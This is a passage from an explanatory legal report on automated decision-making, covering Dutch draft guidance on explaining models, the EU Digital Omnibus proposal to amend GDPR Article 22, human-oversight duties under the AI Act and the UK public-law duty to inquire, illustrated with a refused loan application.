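UK courts don't have to follow this ruling, because the CJEU gave it after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account. Article 22C requires information about the decision but doesn't specify how detailed it must be.

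### The Dutch draft on explaining different models

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tried to set out how the right to an explanation should work in practice in its draft guidelines of 21 April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells, the draft requires two kinds of explanation. An organisation should give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, of what data it may use and how much each factor normally counts. It should also give a personal explanation to anyone who requests it, covering the data it used about them, how much each factor counted in their case and any intermediate scores.

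The regulator interprets "logic" broadly to mean mainly the relationship between the data and the decision. For a scorecard, the lender could meet this requirement by showing how many points the applicant gained or lost for each factor.

For more complex models, the draft suggests showing which factors most affected the outcome, or what changes to the data would have led to a different one. It warns that organisations may need to add more information. For example, the lender could tell the applicant that her income and the size of the loan mattered most, and that it would have approved a smaller loan. But the lender should avoid words such as "may" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court found unclear. This is difficult if the lender is unsure whether its explanation is accurate.

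The draft also treats large neural networks as models that nobody can currently explain adequately. If the final guidelines keep this position, a lender that uses such a network for solely automated refusals may be unable to meet the explanation duty, even with a valid exception. Opacity would then lead to unlawfulness more directly than it does under the claim about human review. The explanation duty depends on what the applicant must be able to understand, so a lender could not meet it by showing that its reviewer had read the payslips.

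That position is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's suggestion that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. A lender can give such an explanation for a neural network, but the regulator could reply that changing one input reveals too little about a model in which thousands of combinations matter. Organisations could raise the difficulty with complex models until the consultation closed on 26 May.

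The draft advises organisations to choose their explanation methods when they design a system. They may withhold some details to protect trade secrets or stop people from gaming the system, but they must point to a concrete risk, tell the person that the explanation is incomplete, and still explain what the algorithm does.

### The proposal to change Article 22

The EU may soon relax its rule for contracts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that includes a new version of Article 22. The new version would replace the right not to be subject to significant, solely automated decisions with a statement that an organisation may take them if it meets one of the conditions.

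The proposal would keep the three conditions of contract, law and explicit consent, but the contract condition would apply even if a human could have taken the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into "a permission with conditions" and give organisations much more discretion. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, also saw the proposal as a move away from a general ban.

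For the refused loan, the change to the contract condition matters more than the switch from prohibition to permission, because under either wording a lender that meets none of the three conditions may not decide automatically. The lender's biggest difficulty at present is that its own employee could have taken the decision. The Commission's text would remove that difficulty, so the lender could refuse loans with an opaque model and no human review, provided that it offered the safeguards, much as a UK lender can.

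A benefits office would gain much less, because it has no contract with claimants and would still need a law or explicit consent. The Commission also kept the word "solely", so organisations would still have to distinguish real human involvement from a token review.

In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, issued a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal. In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) called for clarification of the changes to automated decision-making. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, as the CJEU had interpreted it. Stevens & Bolton report that they did support clarifying the exceptions, as long as the new wording was meaningful and legally sound.

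The Council, which represents the member states, changed its approach several times. Its first compromise text left Article 22's structure as it was, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. In April, the second text reintroduced an amendment. The Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states that this version preserved the prohibition, the right and the wording of all three exceptions. The version also moved the Commission's point about contracts to recital 38, a paragraph of the preamble that guides interpretation. Under that recital, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to decide.

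The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, took the same approach. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* noted that recital 38 now expressly restated the right not to be subject to automated decisions. The draft recital also tells organisations to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. An applicant might argue that a readable scorecard is less intrusive than an equally accurate neural network, although "intrusive" could refer only to how much personal data each uses.

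A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary". The Council's drafts would therefore leave the prohibition in place while giving lenders a good argument that the contract exception covers them.

On 21 October 2026, the member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position, after failing to agree on an earlier version two weeks before. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, identifies the agreed text as document 14756/26. The May draft is a guide to the Council's thinking on Article 22, but the text went through further compromises before October. The main disputes were about other matters, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, concentrates on the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of cyber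 incidents.

The European Parliament has no position yet on any part of the package, including Article 22. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) found that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament should agree its position in February. It can negotiate a final text with the Council only after that. Until a new law takes effect, the current Article 22 applies, and the lender cannot rely on the proposed contract rule.

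### Human oversight under the AI Act

Some duties apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include those for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its relevant capabilities and limits, watch for problems, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

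Article 14 refers to a system's capabilities, its limits and the interpretation tools available, but does not require an overseer to know why a model produced each output. This fits the view that general knowledge of a model can support useful review. The article also shows that EU legislators thought people could oversee complex AI systems, though their assumption is not evidence that people can do so.

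Complying with Article 14 doesn't remove a decision from the scope of Article 22. Suppose one employee watches a dashboard while the lender's model handles 4,000 applications a day. She knows the model's error rates and can stop it if refusals suddenly double. This may be good oversight of the system, but nobody has reviewed the individual applications, so the refusals are solely automated. Another lender might have its staff carefully assess every application but give them a system whose provider never documented its limits. That lender's decisions could fall outside Article 22 even though the system breaches the AI Act.

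Article 86 partly fills a gap in the GDPR's right to an explanation. A person can ask the organisation to explain the role of a high-risk system in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them, even if a human made the decision. The applicant would therefore not have to prove that the employee's review was token before learning how the lender had used the model.

These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Separate amendments to the AI Act have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026). Unlike the proposal on Article 22, these amendments have completed the legislative process. Parliament approved them in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council then gave its final approval (EUbusiness,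 *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The postponement doesn't excuse lenders from complying with Article 22, which already applies.

### The duty to inquire in UK public law

UK public bodies have a further duty, which Lord Diplock set out in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976). A decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". In that case, the House of Lords ruled against the education secretary, who had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish selective grammar schools.

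*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* explains that the duty is part of the requirement that public decisions be rational. The duty applies whether or not a decision is automated or uses personal data. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson applies it to councils that use AI, and warns that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the system's key inputs came from, or how relevant and reliable they are.

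Suppose a council uses a model to rank 500 families waiting for social housing. An official interviews each family but also gives the ranking considerable weight. Her involvement is probably meaningful, so the allocation is not solely automated. But the council never asked the supplier which records the model uses, and some of them are six years old. A family that missed out because the model used their previous, less crowded address could argue that the council failed to make reasonable inquiries.

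The council might not have to explain every calculation. Courts generally let public bodies decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. A council that had checked the age of the records, tested the rankings against past cases and asked the supplier about known errors would have a good defence, even if nobody could say exactly why one family ranked 212th.

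A family that wins such a case usually gets a new decision, which may go against them again. The duty does not apply to private companies, so the refused loan applicant could not use it against her lender.
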